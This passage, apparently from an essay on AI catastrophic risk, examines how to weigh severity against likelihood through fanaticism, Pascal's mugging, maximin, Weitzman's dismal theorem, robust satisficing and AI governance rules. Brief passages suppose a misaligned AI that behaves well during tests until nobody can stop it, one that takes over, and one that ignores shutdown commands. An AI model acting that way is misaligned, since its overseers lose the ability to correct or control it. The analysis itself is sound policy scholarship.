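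Thorstad also tries two changes to the model that should favour Bostrom, but the gain stays modest in both cases when risk is high. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth gains 4.5*v*, compared with nearly 50,000*v* for a 0.2% risk. If the programme cuts the risk by a tenth in every future century, the gain at 20% is five ninths of *v*.

### Whether the danger will pass

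The result changes if risk is high for a few centuries and then falls sharply, an idea that Thorstad calls the "time of perils" and traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. If the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries, nearly all the value of a very large future comes from

*fr* × (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × value of the safe future

The first factor is the extra chance of surviving this century, and the second is the chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous period. The table gives the total gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth, starting from 20%. The unit is the value of one century of human life.

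| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3 |

If the risk did not fall, the gain would be 0.1. The gain can therefore be vast only if a short period of danger is followed by very low risk. Thorstad examines three reasons to expect this and finds none convincing.

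Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad thinks this is too vague to support such a large fall in risk. For example, if each country started to care about everyone in the world, the largest countries would be protecting at most about twenty times as many people as they do now. Extinction could then matter up to twenty times as much to them, but the argument needs a much greater change.

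Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. In his model, consumption drives the risk, as it does with climate change. Thorstad objects that the dangers pessimists fear most, such as rogue AI and engineered pandemics, come from technology rather than consumption. Safety technology can also be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids could steer one towards Earth.

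Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only one in ten thousand per century. A colony on Mars would probably offer little protection against an AI system capable of taking over the Earth.

Thorstad leaves aside a fourth reason, that AI might itself end the dangerous period. This reason matters most for loss of control. If the main danger is the first creation of superintelligence, humanity may face it only once, and a superintelligence that remained under control could help prevent wars and pandemics afterwards. But Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne expect developers to keep using up their safety margins, which suggests that the danger would continue. Nobody has the evidence to decide between these two views.

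Someone who maximises expected value can weight the cases in the table by their probability instead of choosing one. In one case, the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01%. A person who gives that case a 1% chance, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20%, gets an expected gain of about 1.7*v*, of which 1.6*v* comes from the unlikely case.

The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a similar point in reply to Thorstad. The economist Nicholas Stern used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, and Yew-Kwang Ng thought this was at least ten times too high. The expected future is 1,000 years at Stern's figure and 10,000 years at 0.01%, a tenth of it. These average 5,500 years, which corresponds to a constant risk of about 0.018% a year, much closer to Ng's estimate than to Stern's. The post also quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it is overconfident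 to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving a billion years.

This is a good reply to anyone who is certain that risk will stay high. But it lets the most optimistic scenario determine the answer, even for someone who thinks that scenario is unlikely.

### Cumulative risk, background risk and population

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, adds that Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻⁸ is much larger than it sounds. To count all 10¹⁶ lives, Bostrom must mean a reduction in the cumulative risk over a billion years, or ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long at a constant risk, the risk per century must be below about two in a million. Ord's estimate for this century is nearly a hundred thousand times higher. People today can do something about the risk in their own century, but very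 little about the risk in the ten-thousandth. This criticism also loses its force if risk soon falls almost to zero, because a small cut in this century's risk would then reduce the cumulative risk by about the same amount.

Thorstad's second point is that preventing one catastrophe leaves humanity exposed to all the others. He reworks a calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who supposed that a $250 billion programme would cut the risk from biological catastrophes by a hundredth. Under their most pessimistic model of that risk, the programme costs between $0.13 and $5 per year of life saved. If the total risk from all causes is 20% per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If, in addition, the programme lowers the risk only in this century, the cost is between $250 and $1,000. Thorstad compares these figures with the best global health charities, which he takes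 to save a year of life for about $100.

The background-risk objection has less force against work on AI, at least for people who think AI is the main danger. In Ord's estimates, AI accounts for about 60% of the total risk, so cutting AI risk by 1% cuts the total by about 0.6%. For someone who thinks AI contributes only 2% of the total, the same work is worth a thirtieth as much.

Thorstad's third point is that there may be far fewer future people than Bostrom assumes. Bostrom multiplies the population the Earth could support by the time available, but birth rates are falling, and in most developed countries they are already too low to maintain the population. According to a projection that Thorstad cites, if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. With 30 billion future lives, reducing the risk by 10⁻⁸ saves an expected 300. However,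 a projection of birth rates over many centuries is very uncertain, and it doesn't apply to minds that run on computers.

Together these objections can shrink Bostrom's figures by many orders of magnitude, but they don't remove the underlying problem. If a future of 10¹⁶ lives has only a 1% chance of being possible, its expected size is still 10¹⁴ lives, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving it is worth 100 lives in expectation.

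### Pascal's mugging

That kind of reasoning can justify almost anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky described the problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*, in which a stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless he is paid. He worried that if an AI calculated every probability and never dismissed one as too small, tiny differences between tiny probabilities would dominate its decisions.

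*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. He thinks the chance that the mugger will keep his promise is one in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days, compared with the one he would give up, and Pascal hands over the wallet. If he had given a lower probability, the mugger would have promised more.

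Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version that needs no magic. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret organisation is about to release a deadly plague, and that the price of a pint would keep a vaccine factory running. The descendant puts the chance that this is all true at one in a quadrillion. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the money would save ten lives in expectation. He then raises Thorstad's point about background risk, objecting that humanity will almost certainly die out early from some other cause, and puts that chance at 99%. The remaining 1% is enough to defeat the objection, because the money would still save a tenth of a life in expectation.

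Balfour's mugger then points out that every action has some tiny chance of affecting humanity's survival. Driving to one supermarket instead of another might cause a collision with a diplomat about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that he could invent an equally alarming story about the other supermarket. But the two probabilities are unlikely to be exactly equal, and with so many lives at stake, even a tiny difference would determine where he should shop.

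The principle behind these cases is called fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the claim that for any probability ε above zero, however small, and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* such that a chance ε of *V* is better than *v* for certain. Anyone who ranks options by expected value and sets no limit on how valuable an outcome can be has to accept this, because ε*V* exceeds *v* whenever *V* is greater than *v*/ε.

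Expected value reasoning seems harmless at ordinary probabilities. The essay *Expected Value Fanaticism* starts with a choice between saving one life for certain and taking a 1% chance of saving 1,000, which saves ten lives in expectation. Wilkinson applies the same arithmetic to a donor who can spend $2,000 either on bed nets that will certainly save one person from malaria or on research that might let blissful minds exist for ever on an exotic form of matter. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

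### What each way out costs

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every alternative to fanaticism has a serious drawback. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Next he offers a hundred years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and barely lowers the odds. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting any extra life, and dies that night.

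The proof generalises this story. Suppose that a slightly lower probability is always acceptable in return for a sufficiently larger prize. A series of such exchanges can then bring the probability down from certainty to any level above zero. If each ticket is better than the one before, and "better than" carries over from one step to the next, the last ticket is better than the first. There are only three ways to respond:

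- Accept the last ticket, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness and which is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- Refuse some exchange, however much larger the prize, which they call timidity.
- Deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

They say little about the third response. Most of the debate is about how to refuse an exchange without absurd results.

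In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Nicholas Smith proposes something similar, but Wilkinson points out that Smith's preferred version sets the threshold below the probability of the least likely outcome whenever there are finitely many outcomes. It therefore does not prevent fanaticism in choices like Pascal's.

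One difficulty with ignoring small probabilities is deciding what counts as a single outcome. In a lottery with a billion tickets, each of which wins a prize, every particular result is extremely unlikely, but nobody should ignore them all. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that people who ignore small probabilities need a procedure for recognising such cases, and that one kind of procedure brings back the fanatical verdicts they wanted to avoid.

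Beckstead and Thomas suggest a more careful rule, which ignores only the extreme best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. The threshold is still strangely important under this rule, since saving one life with a probability just above it would be at least as good as saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* lists the threshold's arbitrariness among the main objections to rounding down, along with the fact that very unlikely events are sometimes important.

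Another way to refuse an exchange is to cap utility, the measure of how much an outcome counts in a decision. Each extra life then adds less than the one before, and no prize is large enough to make up for a tiny probability. Many economists favour such a cap.

The drawback is that choices then depend on remote events. If enough good things have happened in distant galaxies, the total is already close to the limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty here would add almost nothing. In Wilkinson's version, someone might need to know how well people lived in ancient Egypt before deciding which charity to support.

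A limit on how bad things can get, which is the limit that matters for catastrophes, is even harder to accept. Near that limit, a 9.9% chance of a trillion deaths could be no worse than a 10% chance of a billion. Beckstead and Thomas see no reason to think that additional suffering matters less when there is already more of it.

Wilkinson therefore accepts fanaticism. He also argues that intuitions about small probabilities are a poor guide. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of one in 100 as when the rate was one in a million.

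But acceptance also creates problems. Consider a gamble that pays 2 units with a probability of one half, 4 with a probability of one quarter, 8 with a probability of one eighth, and so on. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite. The gamble is better than any prize it can pay, and a person who had just won would always want to exchange the winnings for another try. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories lead to gambles of this kind even without the expected-value formula. They also show that, on modest assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good, as in Pascal's original wager about heaven.

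Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, finds that the general principles behind the arguments from distant galaxies and ancient civilisations are inconsistent with fanaticism, although restricted versions of those principles support it. Every position in this debate has strange results, so an argument's fanatical form is not a decisive objection to it, but it is a good reason to prefer an argument that does not depend on vast numbers.

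### Whether loss of control is such a case

Most estimates of the danger from AI are far higher than one in a quadrillion. The median AI researcher's estimate is 5%, and even the median sceptic in the 2023 debate put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.12%, or about one in 800. People insure their houses against less likely events. Only someone whose estimate is many times lower can object that loss of control is too improbable to think about.

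The chance that a particular person or programme prevents the catastrophe is much smaller than the chance that the catastrophe happens. Suppose that 10,000 researchers together lower the risk from 5% to 4%. As a group, they have a one-in-100 chance of preventing the catastrophe, which averages out to one in a million for each researcher.

The post *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* takes a reduction in extinction risk of 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar as a typical standard for worthwhile projects. At that rate, spending $1 million would have about a one-in-five-million chance of preventing extinction, and spending $10 billion would have about a one-in-500 chance. The rate is a target that funders might set, not a measured effect, and it would fall as spending rose.

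The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such risks with voting, which hardly anyone regards as a Pascal's mugging. In a hypothetical election, one vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the result, and the better government would be worth $1,000 to each of 300 million people. The vote's expected value to society is therefore $30,000, even though it will almost certainly not change the result.

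Voting differs from the mugger's offer because voters' small chances of changing the result add up. If enough people vote, together they are certain to decide the election, whereas if a million people gave their wallets to the same mugger, the chance that he had magic powers would still be one in 10 quadrillion. Safety research is like voting in this respect, provided that the field as a whole has a reasonable chance of lowering the risk.

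The comparison is weakest on that condition. Everybody knows how votes produce a winner, and past elections show how often the result is close, but there is no comparable evidence that AI safety research prevents catastrophes. If the field's chance of success is one in a billion rather than one in 100, dividing the credit among its members doesn't make their position more like a voter's.

The comparison also shows a problem with each person ignoring small probabilities separately. If each of the 10,000 researchers ignored any chance below one in 100,000, all of them would quit, and the risk would rise from 4% back to 5%. It makes more sense to apply the threshold to the group's combined effect. In *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* (summarized on the Effective Altruism Forum), Petra Kosonen argues that discounting small probabilities does not defeat the case for giving priority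 to the far future.

A government deciding whether to fund a whole field has a larger chance of making a difference than a single donor does, so the problem of fanaticism matters less to it. It can often leave future generations out of the calculation. Even if the risk of extinction is one in a million, the lowest estimate in the 2023 debate, cutting that risk by 1% would save an expected 80 lives among the eight billion people alive today.

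If the risk is one in a billion, the same cut saves an expected 0.08 of a life, and hardly any programme would be worth its cost on that basis. Including Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives raises the expected number saved to 100,000. A person who supports the programme only because of those future lives is in the same position as Pascal with the mugger. So is a person who supports it for that reason while believing that the danger is substantial but the programme has almost no chance of reducing it.

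## The case for precaution when probabilities are unknown

The arguments so far multiply severity by a probability, however small. Some people deny that anyone can defend a probability of losing control of AI, and the experts who offer one disagree enormously. Decision theorists call this deep uncertainty. One response is to ignore likelihood and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which gives severity more weight than any other argument does.

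In 1921, the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes both distinguished risks that people can measure from uncertainty that they can't. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) repeats the philosopher Jon Elster's example of a political scientist who could state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though nobody would act on it. Sunstein thinks the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years may be uncertain in the same way, and sees no basis for choosing between 10% and 60%.

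### Maximin

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In a hypothetical example, a government must either let companies build far more capable AI systems or restrain them. The scores show how good each outcome would be.

| | Control would hold | Control would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 |
| Restrain | 20 | 20 |

Restraint scores 20 in both columns because nobody builds the systems. Maximin compares −1,000 with 20 and selects restraint, and would do so even if the chance of failure were one in a billion. A government that maximised expected value would need the probability of failure, *p*. It would proceed if

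100 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p* > 20

which is true whenever *p* is below about 7.3%.

Maximin also ignores what restraint gives up. It would still select restraint if successful AI were worth 10,000 instead of 100. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, lists several other conservative rules, including minimax regret, which selects the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best choice for the circumstances. In the table, proceeding could fall short by 1,020 and restraint by only 80, so this rule also selects restraint. But if successful AI were worth 10,000, restraint could fall short by 9,980, and the rule would select proceeding. Two cautious rules that don't use probabilities can therefore favor opposite choices about AI.

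*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. The first is that people without precise probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The second is that bad outcomes deserve extra attention even when the probabilities are known. Only the first reason depends on not knowing the probabilities, so better evidence about AI would weaken it.

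### The conditions for using it

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner imagines a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you had no idea how likely the shooting was, you would be foolish to risk it for an extra $50.

Sunstein explains that Gardiner bases a version of the precautionary principle on John Rawls's three conditions for maximin: there are no reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the person choosing cares little about what they would give up by being cautious. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. Sunstein similarly thinks maximin makes most sense when one option has a much worse worst case than the other and avoiding that option doesn't sacrifice very large gains.

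AI only partly meets the condition about probabilities. Nobody can justify an exact figure, but that doesn't mean we know nothing. Sunstein uses the term "bounded uncertainty" for cases in which people know the range a probability falls in but not where in that range it falls. Suppose someone accepts only that the chance of losing control is between 1% and 50%. If a research programme is worth its cost at 1%, they can support it without relying on maximin. But they can't settle the choice in the table this way, because the break-even point of 7.3% is within their range.

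The worst case for AI is unacceptable, so the dispute is about whether it is realistic. According to Hopster, who writes about precaution and climate uncertainty, scholars who disagree about much else agree that far-fetched threats don't justify precaution. Applying that standard still involves judging likelihood because, as Sunstein points out, someone who calls an outcome unrealistic has already judged its probability to be very low. Yann LeCun, who dismisses the threat from AI, would reject the argument at this step. The precautionary argument requires sceptics and pessimists to agree that the danger is credible, even if they don't agree on a probability.

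Whether caution requires little sacrifice depends on the measure. Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, so a permanent ban would fail this condition. Research on control would meet it, and so would requiring companies to report serious incidents. However, Sunstein accepts that the argument risks being trivial when caution requires almost no sacrifice, since nobody needs a special principle to justify spending $1 to remove a possible catastrophe. The argument is most useful for measures that have large enough drawbacks to be controversial but leave most of AI's benefits intact.

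*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses Sunstein's earlier "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" to argue that the worst case justifies regulating AI even without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. That conclusion is reasonable for light regulation, but justifying strict regulation would first require showing that the lost benefits are small.

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend a much stricter rule. If people suspect that an action could severely harm the public, nobody should take it without near-certainty that it is safe, and the burden of proof falls on those who want to go ahead. Taleb and colleagues intend the rule for "ruin" problems, in which a whole system could fail completely. They applied it to genetically modified crops but not to nuclear energy, whose harms they considered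 more limited. No company could show with near-certainty that an AI system far more capable than today's is safe, so the rule would amount to a ban on such systems. Its record also gives some reason to doubt it, since Sunstein remarks that genetically modified crops and nuclear power, both favourite examples of earlier writers on precaution, now look badly out of date as examples.

### Restraint has worst cases too

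Sunstein objects in *The Paralyzing Principle* that every option carries risks, so anyone who tries to guard against all of them must forbid every option, including doing nothing. With AI, restraint may delay medical advances, and a careful developer that stops may let a careless one take the lead.

The second possibility can reverse the result in the table. Suppose that when one government restrains its companies, a foreign rival builds the same systems and loses control of them. The worst outcome of restraint is then also −1,000, and the two options tie under maximin. If the rival's carelessness made that outcome even one point worse, proceeding would be the maximin choice, however unlikely the rival was to catch up.

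The cautious choice for one company may differ from the cautious choice for all of them together. A company that pauses alone leaves its competitors free to continue, whereas an agreement among all the leading countries would remove most of the danger of competitors continuing, if they kept to it.

Protection against other catastrophes has to be paid for from the same budget. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, imagines 12 possible catastrophes, each of which would justify spending 10% of GDP if it were the only one. Protecting against all 12 would cost 120% of GDP. A society that follows maximin cannot divide a limited budget between AI, pandemics and nuclear war, because doing so requires knowing which threats are more likely.

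### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

Defenders of caution can reply that a restriction is easier to reverse than a loss of control. It can therefore be worth giving up some benefits to keep a choice open. Economists call the value of keeping it open option value.

Suppose that in the earlier example control has a 5% chance of failing. Waiting five years would mean losing 10 points but learning in advance whether control would fail.

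| Option | Control would hold (95%) | Control would fail (5%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed now | 100 | −1,000 | 45 |
| Restrain permanently | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wait, then choose | 90 | 10 | 86 |
| Proceed now, if failure were reversible | 100 | −50 | 92.5 |

Waiting is much better than either proceeding at once or giving up for good, and the last row shows that this is because failure is irreversible. If people could recover from a failure with a loss of 50 points, the best way to learn would be to go ahead. Waiting, like research, is worthwhile only if what people learn could change their decision.

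The arguments from option value and maximin conflict here. The worst score from waiting is 10 and the worst from permanent restraint is 20, so maximin would select permanent restraint.

Irreversibility can also count against caution. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, but a country also can't recover the money it spends on cutting emissions. Pindyck notes that these two kinds of irreversibility have opposite implications for climate policy. The same is true of AI, since a pause can lead to deaths and a careful developer that loses its lead may never regain it.

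"Wait and see" can mean delaying regulation or delaying AI development. Sunstein quotes US government guidance, in force until 2023, that told regulators to consider deferring a decision while they gathered data, though it warned that delay has costs. If a regulator defers a rule on AI, companies can keep building AI systems in the meantime. Keeping options open therefore supports a pause if building the systems is the irreversible step, but supports leaving companies alone if regulating them is.

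### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman reached a precautionary conclusion while still using expected value. His "dismal theorem" concerns situations in which the probability of a loss falls too slowly as the size of the loss grows. In the invented table below, each loss is ten times as large as the one above it. Each is a hundred times less likely than the one above it on the left, but only five times less likely on the right.

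| Loss | Probability, falling fast | Expected loss | Probability, falling slowly | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 50 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 250 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 | 1 in 1,250 | 0.8 |

The total on the left stays below 0.112 however many rows are added. On the right, each row adds twice as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit.

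Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that global warming may resemble the right-hand side:

1. Suppose that the possible amounts of warming follow a bell curve. Extreme warming then becomes unlikely very quickly.
2. Nobody knows how wide the curve is. Scientists must estimate its width from limited data, and the true width may be greater.
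3. Allowing for this makes extreme warming more likely, and its probability now falls slowly. More data reduces the effect, but no finite amount removes it.
4. In a standard economic formula, an extra dollar becomes infinitely valuable as people's consumption approaches zero. The harm from extreme warming therefore grows faster than its probability falls.

The expected benefit of reducing warming then has no finite limit. Taken literally, this would mean giving up nearly 100% of GDP to prevent warming, which Weitzman didn't recommend. He made the benefit finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, but found that its size then depended on the value of civilisation's survival, which nobody knows how to measure. He described the theorem as a "generalized precautionary principle" for situations where the possible losses are unlimited. In Weitzman (2011), he was more committed to the basic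 ideas than to the technical details.

### The objections of Nordhaus and Pindyck

The Yale economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. An ordinary economic formula can produce fanaticism here too. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) shows that if zero consumption is infinitely bad, society would have to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, a decimal point followed by almost a million zeros.

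Nordhaus also looked for evidence in the economic history of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Severe declines were fairly common, but the largest were so rare that the expected loss would be infinite only if risk aversion, a measure of how steeply harm rises as people get poorer, was at least 4, which he considered unrealistically high. But his estimates for the very worst declines would lower the threshold to about 3.3, which is within the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck gives as usual. Past wars and depressions are also a poor guide to a disaster without precedent.

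His other objection is that the theorem contains no policies. An infinite expected loss doesn't show that any particular measure would reduce it.

Pindyck accepts that losing nearly all consumption would be terrible, since it usually means death, but denies that it would be infinitely bad. If the harm has an upper limit, so does the expected benefit of preventing it. He compares two probability curves for warming, chosen so that both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C.

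| Warming of at least | Curve that falls fast | Curve that falls slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 36% | 23% |
| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 10°C | 0.67% | 4.1% |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |

The slowly falling curve makes extreme warming far more likely, but it doesn't always justify more spending. In Pindyck's basic model, the faster-falling curve justifies more spending if harm stops rising at any level of warming up to nearly 10°C, because that curve gives moderate warming a higher probability.

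### What carries over to AI

The infinite expected loss does not apply to AI if only people alive today count. Loss of control could kill at most about eight billion people, so expected deaths can't exceed that number. Removing that limit means counting future generations or valuing civilisation for its own sake, which brings back the difficulties of very large numbers.

Weitzman's point about limited data applies with more force to AI than to the climate. Pindyck's two curves give almost the same probability for 4.5°C of warming but differ nearly 400-fold for 20°C, so observing moderate warming would barely help us tell which is right. Similarly, we could learn little from a long record of minor AI failures about how quickly the probability falls as the harm grows. Climate scientists at least have a measurable quantity and a physical theory. Weitzman drew on 22 studies to estimate a 5% chance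 of more than 10°C of eventual warming, while Nordhaus rejected his way of combining them and used ice cores to argue for an upper limit of about 12°C. Researchers have no comparable basis for arguing about AI.

Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen disasters that might be as bad as extreme climate change. He thought climate change was the most worrying, but admitted that this might be "little more than raw intuition". He worried less about asteroids because astronomers know roughly how often large ones hit the Earth. He also worried less about genetically modified crops because evolution has already tried countless combinations of genes, which suggests that the crops are unlikely to overrun wild plants. Neither kind of evidence exists for AI systems more capable than people. On Weitzman's reasoning, that ignorance is a reason for more concern, though Nordhaus's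 objection still applies, since not knowing the risk doesn't help us identify which measures would work.

Pindyck reaches a similar practical conclusion without the theorem. He thinks people should reduce a "near-existential and not totally improbable threat" if they can. This is close to the ordinary argument from expected loss, and it requires judging that the threat is not totally improbable.

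### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face a practical version of this problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

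*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which adopted the idea for state policy, quotes the 2025 wording as a warning that early measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary". The 2026 version adds the danger that a bad measure will persist, which strengthens the case for measures that expire or that governments can easily revise.

The 2025 edition also shows how quickly evidence goes out of date. Its contributors finished writing on 5 December 2024. Before the report was published in January, OpenAI announced results from its o3 model, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note asking readers to remember that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written.

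Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They point out that calls for more evidence helped delay regulation of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. These precedents are somewhat one-sided because both dangers turned out to be real, and a fair comparison would include false alarms. The paper's main proposal, which doesn't depend on these precedents, is that the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence by helping people identify, study and debate the risks of AI.

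Such rules make both mistakes less likely, because governments can find out that the danger is small before they restrict much, or find out sooner that it is large. The rules help least if a misaligned system behaves well until nobody can stop it, because conclusive evidence would then come only when control was lost.

### Doing acceptably across many futures

Robust satisficing is a middle position between maximising expected value and preparing only for the worst. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes it as first deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances.

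Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, assess the idea as a rule for long-term policy. They draw on a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, an American research organisation. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* illustrates this method with the design of flood walls. Analysts test each design in many plausible futures to see where it fails. They then add new designs, revise the list of futures and repeat the tests until they understand the trade-offs.

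In a hypothetical example, an AI policy is good enough if it avoids catastrophe and keeps most of the benefits that are safely available.

| Future | Full speed | One country halts | Staged development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems are easy to control | Good enough | Fails: benefits lost | Good enough |
| Hard to control, with early warnings | Fails: catastrophe | Good enough | Good enough |
| Hard to control, without warnings | Fails: catastrophe | Good enough | Fails: catastrophe |
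| Controllable with care, but a careless rival is close behind | Good enough | Fails: catastrophe | Good enough |

Under staged development, companies may build more capable systems only after the previous ones have been tested. This policy is good enough in three of the four futures, while each of the other two policies is good enough in only two. Maximin, which compares policies by their worst outcomes, can't rank the three policies if the catastrophes are equally bad, since each policy has one catastrophic outcome.

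Mogensen and Thorstad discuss two challenges to robust satisficing. One is that it may be plausible only because people implicitly rely on probabilities. If the third future in the table were split into two, one in which systems hide their intentions during tests and one in which they change afterwards, the halt would be good enough in three futures out of five, the same as staged development, even though nothing about the world had changed. Anyone who called the split unfair would have to claim that the two new futures together are no more likely than the original one, which is a claim about probability.

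The other challenge is to explain why anyone should settle for good enough, since a person could try to do as well as possible and still prefer options that hold up in many futures. The result also depends heavily on the threshold for good enough. If a policy only had to avoid catastrophe, the halt would succeed in three of the original four futures and tie with staged development.

The method is more useful for improving policies than for ranking them. Staged development fails when there are no warnings, so analysts would look for ways to produce them, such as better methods for detecting a system that behaves well only during tests. They would also look for a kind of halt that rivals would join. Analysts can do both without agreeing on the probability of losing control, although they would need to agree on it to decide how much to spend on each.

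## How governments and AI companies weigh severity against likelihood

Governments and AI companies have started to act on loss of control without agreeing how likely it is. Their rules mostly select the dangers a developer must examine by severity, then leave the developer to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. None of the main rules sets a maximum probability, although regulators set one for nuclear reactors and airliners.

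### Two public statements

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement gives no probability, cause or remedy. David Krueger, who suggested the format, hoped one sentence would attract broader agreement than a long letter.

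The argument from severity compares AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Governments prepare for these without agreeing on how likely they are, so it would be odd to insist on an agreed probability for AI. The comparison is fair on severity but weaker on evidence, because diseases and nuclear weapons have already killed people on a large scale.

The second statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in July 2026, signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It concerns loss of control and does not mention extinction. The signatories see "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

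The statement uses the word "real" instead of giving a probability, so people with very different estimates could accept it. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a comment about a "deadly race" that humanity must slow in order to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to establish common knowledge about the "possible need" for coordination.

The signatories' request is also modest. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, in case society needs "the option to buy time", but they didn't ask anyone to slow down. By the argument from option value, developing these tools requires giving up far less than using them, so a fairly low probability of needing them is enough to justify the effort.

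### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, as the chairs who led the drafting, including Bengio, explain in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

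Signatories to the code must always assess four risks: loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues point out that this wording does not imply the loss is irreversible. The wording also sets no minimum level of harm, so a model ignoring shutdown commands for an hour would arguably count as loss of control.

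Severity and probability enter at a later stage:

1. The developer writes scenarios in which people lose control of the model.
2. It estimates the probability and severity of the harm, in numbers or in words. One example in the code is "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high".
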